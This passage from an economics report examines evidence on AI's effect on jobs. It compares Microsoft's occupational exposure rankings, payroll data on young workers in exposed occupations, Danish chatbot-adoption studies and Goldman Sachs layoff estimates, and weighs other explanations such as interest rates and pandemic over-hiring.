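Translation is easy to hand to a machine because the client can receive the result as text, checking it can take little effort, and nobody has to be present. Several other occupations near the top of Microsoft's ranking share some of these traits. The last column below is a judgement about the work and isn't part of Microsoft's data.

| Occupation | Score | US employees, 2023 | How closely the work resembles translation |
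|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.454 | 49,000 | Text that the buyer can read and judge |
| Sales representatives of services | 0.449 | 1.1 million | Much of it is messages, but a large sale may need a meeting |
| Customer service representatives | 0.408 | 2.9 million | Text or speech, and the customer soon notices a useless answer |
| Technical writers | 0.373 | 48,000 | Text, but checking it takes someone who knows the product |
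| Proofreaders | 0.369 | 5,500 | Text, with the original at hand for comparison |
| Editors | 0.367 | 96,000 | Text, but much of the job is deciding what to publish |

Advertising copy may be even easier than translation to hand over to a language model, because clients can read the copy themselves, while many translation clients can't read the language they are paying for. Freelance writing job posts fell about as steeply after ChatGPT's release as posts for translation between Western languages. Customer service matters most for total employment, since it has about 55 times as many employees as translation.

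The ranking takes little account of whether a worker has to be present. Passenger attendants, who look after people on trains and ships, score 0.376 and rank just above editors. They spend much of their time answering questions, which chatbots also do, but they also have to be there to help people off trains.

Legal support workers, such as paralegals, produce documents, but they score only 0.06 in Microsoft's data, slightly below construction workers at 0.07. That score is hard to believe as a measure of what a model could do for them. People probably didn't bring much legal paperwork to a free chatbot in 2024, so most of the relevant activities fell below the study's usage threshold. A lawyer must also take responsibility for a paralegal's draft, which makes checking it more work, but this wouldn't lower the Microsoft score. The problem could also affect the Bureau of Labor Statistics'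 exposure categories, which now use these scores.

### Equal exposure, different demand

Even a perfect exposure score would not measure how buyers respond to lower prices. Two occupations could each have an α of 0.4 but differ in their elasticity of demand, e. If all tasks take equal time, a model halves the time for the exposed ones, and competition passes the saving on to buyers, then each unit of work takes 80 per cent as long and costs 20 per cent less. Total hours are multiplied by 0.8^(1 − e), so they fall by 11 per cent in the occupation where e is 0.5 and rise by 12 per cent in the one where e is 1.5.

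Cash machines are a well-known example of rising demand. They took over one of bank tellers' main tasks, but the number of tellers grew because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tomlinson and colleagues use this case to argue against assuming that the jobs in which AI acts most directly will disappear. Differences in demand may also be why app development gained share on Upwork while web development lost it.

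Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI increased employment where it helped workers and reduced employment where it replaced them. It puts the net effect in the year to April 2026 at about 16,000 fewer new jobs a month and an unemployment rate 0.1 percentage points higher.

### Young workers in American payroll data

The most detailed test of the rankings uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' β score, using GPT-4's ratings, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

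Since 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have about 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have about 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. The shortfall has grown since July 2025, when it was 15 per cent.

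The ranking was a poor guide to changes in employment for workers outside the 22 to 25 age group. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

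Firms mainly reduced their hiring of young people. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base salaries changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

How people use AI predicted employment better than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which classifies requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. They analysed both kinds of use and total use together. Across occupations, young workers' employment had fallen by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks. Total use had no clear relationship of its own with their employment. For workers over 40, employment was slightly higher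 in occupations where people mostly worked with the model.

Translation probably belongs mostly to the first kind, since someone who pastes in a letter and asks for it in French has handed over the whole task. The researchers suggest that beginners suffered most partly because AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience, though they call the evidence for this explanation suggestive. Interpreters similarly report the disappearance of simple first jobs.

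### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Fortune (2026) recounts that critics objected as soon as the first version of the payroll study came out in August 2025, pointing to possible causes other than AI. Interest rates had started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs make firms hire less. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut back even without AI. In both cases, young people looking for a first job would be among the first affected.

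Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison takes into account | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
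| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0% |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, partly because the jobs they affect most, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rate changes and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

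Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the gap either, at least not alone. The gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are. But exposed occupations in general boomed during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 percentage points until mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, could be a return to normal, but the other 17 came afterwards.

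Over-hiring could still have shrunk the group aged 22 to 25 below its old size if firms with too many recent recruits stopped hiring for years while those recruits grew older. The next age group should then have grown in exposed occupations, but employment of people aged 26 to 30 was about 5 per cent lower there than in the least exposed ones, a difference that could be chance.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Taking the share of graduates into account halves the estimate, and with all three factors included, it could be due to chance. Students whose education suffered during the pandemic may have been less attractive to employers regardless of AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs still lost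 young workers while the least exposed gained them, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring remote work accounts for. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that it accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link.

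The 19 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country, whatever its cause. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. Separate government administrative records, however, show a similar pattern by age and industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

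### Danish firms that adopted chatbots and firms that didn't

Danish data show who used AI, whereas exposure scores show where people could use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines surveys with official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The latest survey has answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalists, customer support specialists, legal professionals and software developers, but not translators.

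They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the tools arrived. The average difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2 per cent. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations or among daily users. Users saved time, but 85 per cent said they spent it on other tasks. Some took on new work, such as checking AI output.

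Humlum and Vestergaard also found that jobs for young people in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer young people or lose more of them than other workplaces. If AI were letting firms manage without beginners, the decline should have been largest in the firms that had adopted it. The Danish finding is the strongest evidence against the AI explanation of the American data.

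Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't misses two ways AI can reduce hiring. A firm can lose work to AI without using it. If a translation agency's clients start using a chatbot themselves, the agency will hire fewer beginners even if it bans chatbots itself. Firms may also delay hiring because they expect AI to improve.

The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data, at a time when few models could work through a long task alone. A 2 per cent limit on the effect of 2024's chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how much the agents available now affect jobs.

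The Danish study found one change that might affect pay later. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, where newcomers don't need a formal qualification. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers, but too few people moved to raise the average. People eager to change careers may also be keener to try new tools.

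### The 208,000 layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a total of 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled after resignations, so it misses the reduced hiring that accounts for the decline in the payroll data.

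The count can also be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs when it has lost customers or needs money for something else. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres might attribute all the cuts to AI, even though software replaced none of those workers.

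Monthly counts of the job cuts that employers blame on AI change too quickly to be a good measure of what AI can do. According to Lichtenberg, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The count fell even though models did not get worse over the summer. Market and economic conditions are now the reason companies give most often for their 2026 cuts.

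Goldman also estimates AI's effect without relying on what companies say. In June 2026 it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. It finds that industries with more AI use have had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, although this comparison alone can't show that AI was the cause. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services as well.

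The occupations Goldman singles out only partly match the rankings. It sees AI reducing employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. Customer service is near the top of Microsoft's ranking, but graphic designers are in the middle. They would have been in the top 3 per cent on coverage alone, but dropped because Copilot was bad at visual design in 2024. Image generators have improved greatly since, so designers who relied on a ranking based on what a chatbot could do two years ago would have been falsely reassured.

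Goldman's work on layoffs also points to a different age group from the payroll study. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, taking about five weeks longer to find a new job. Both results can be true, because the payroll study found that firms hire fewer beginners, while Goldman looked at people who had already lost a job. A 45-year-old translator dismissed by an agency could search for a long time even if most translators of that age keep their jobs, and a graduate the agency never hired wouldn't appear in the layoff figures.
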